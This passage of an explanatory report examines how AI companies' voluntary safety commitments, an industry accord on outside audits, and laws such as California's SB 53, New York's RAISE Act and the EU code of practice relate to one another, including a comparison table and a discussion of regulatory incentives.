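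Anthropic's pledge came 17 days before the accord, so it may have helped put outside evaluation on the agenda. But the accord requires less, because an external auditor can check a company's controls without seeing what an employee sees. A broad agreement with a low standard can weaken a stronger commitment by giving whoever made that commitment something easier to comply with, and OpenAI seems to have used the accord this way. At Meta, the accord replaced no stronger promise, so it cannot have had this effect.

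For two months the companies had no common timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but will find it harder to judge whether the auditor has enough access to discover anything the company would rather hide.

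### When a company's practice becomes law

A first mover can also bind its rivals indirectly, if legislators require everyone to adopt its practice. Anthropic says that its policy and similar ones helped to inform California's law SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that it had set out to encourage such rules. Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, likewise say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules.

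| | Must the company publish a safety framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Must it stop if risks are too high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's 2023 policy** | No law required it | Anthropic promised to, but could revise it | Yes, with an exception |
| **California's SB 53, in force since January 2026** | Yes | Yes | Only if its own framework says so |
| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Yes | Yes | Only if its own framework says so |
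| **European code of practice, 2025** | It must write one and give it to regulators | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes, by criteria the company sets |

The two American laws turned the least demanding part of Anthropic's policy into a rule for large developers, who can no longer decline to have a framework or quietly ignore the one they have. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. But the state's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, far less than a leading company could gain by releasing a major model on time.

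Legislators in both states had tried to go further. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The New York legislature passed a similar ban as part of the RAISE Act in 2025, but the state removed the ban when it brought the act closer to California's law. Karnofsky has observed that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what no one has tried. When these legislators were deciding, several companies had promised to stop in dangerous conditions, but none had shown what stopping would involve.

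The European code comes closest to the promise that Anthropic withdrew. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Anthropic signed in 2025, so it still has a version of this duty in Europe, although it sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. Meta refused to sign, but it is still subject to the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. The act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

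European governments were already negotiating the AI Act when Anthropic published its policy, and would probably have required some kind of risk management without it. The companies' frameworks seem to have influenced the form of the requirement more than the decision to impose it.

Turning promises into law also gives companies a reason to promise less. If California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise against including a duty to pause. This incentive was probably not the main cause of Anthropic's version 3.0, although the company published it less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since before the bill passed, and Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations. The incentive could still affect rivals writing their first frameworks.

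In his November essay, Amodei proposed that laws also govern the pace of AI development. He wants them to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself without human control, and slow the most advanced work. He writes that Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalize them over time. Anthropic can show legislators a working example of embedded evaluation, and its main American rivals have already committed, under the accord, to a weaker form of outside audit. To get a limit on speed, it would have to persuade legislators to require something its rivals have endorsed only in words. A broad federal law could also override existing state rules, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei opposes such a law.
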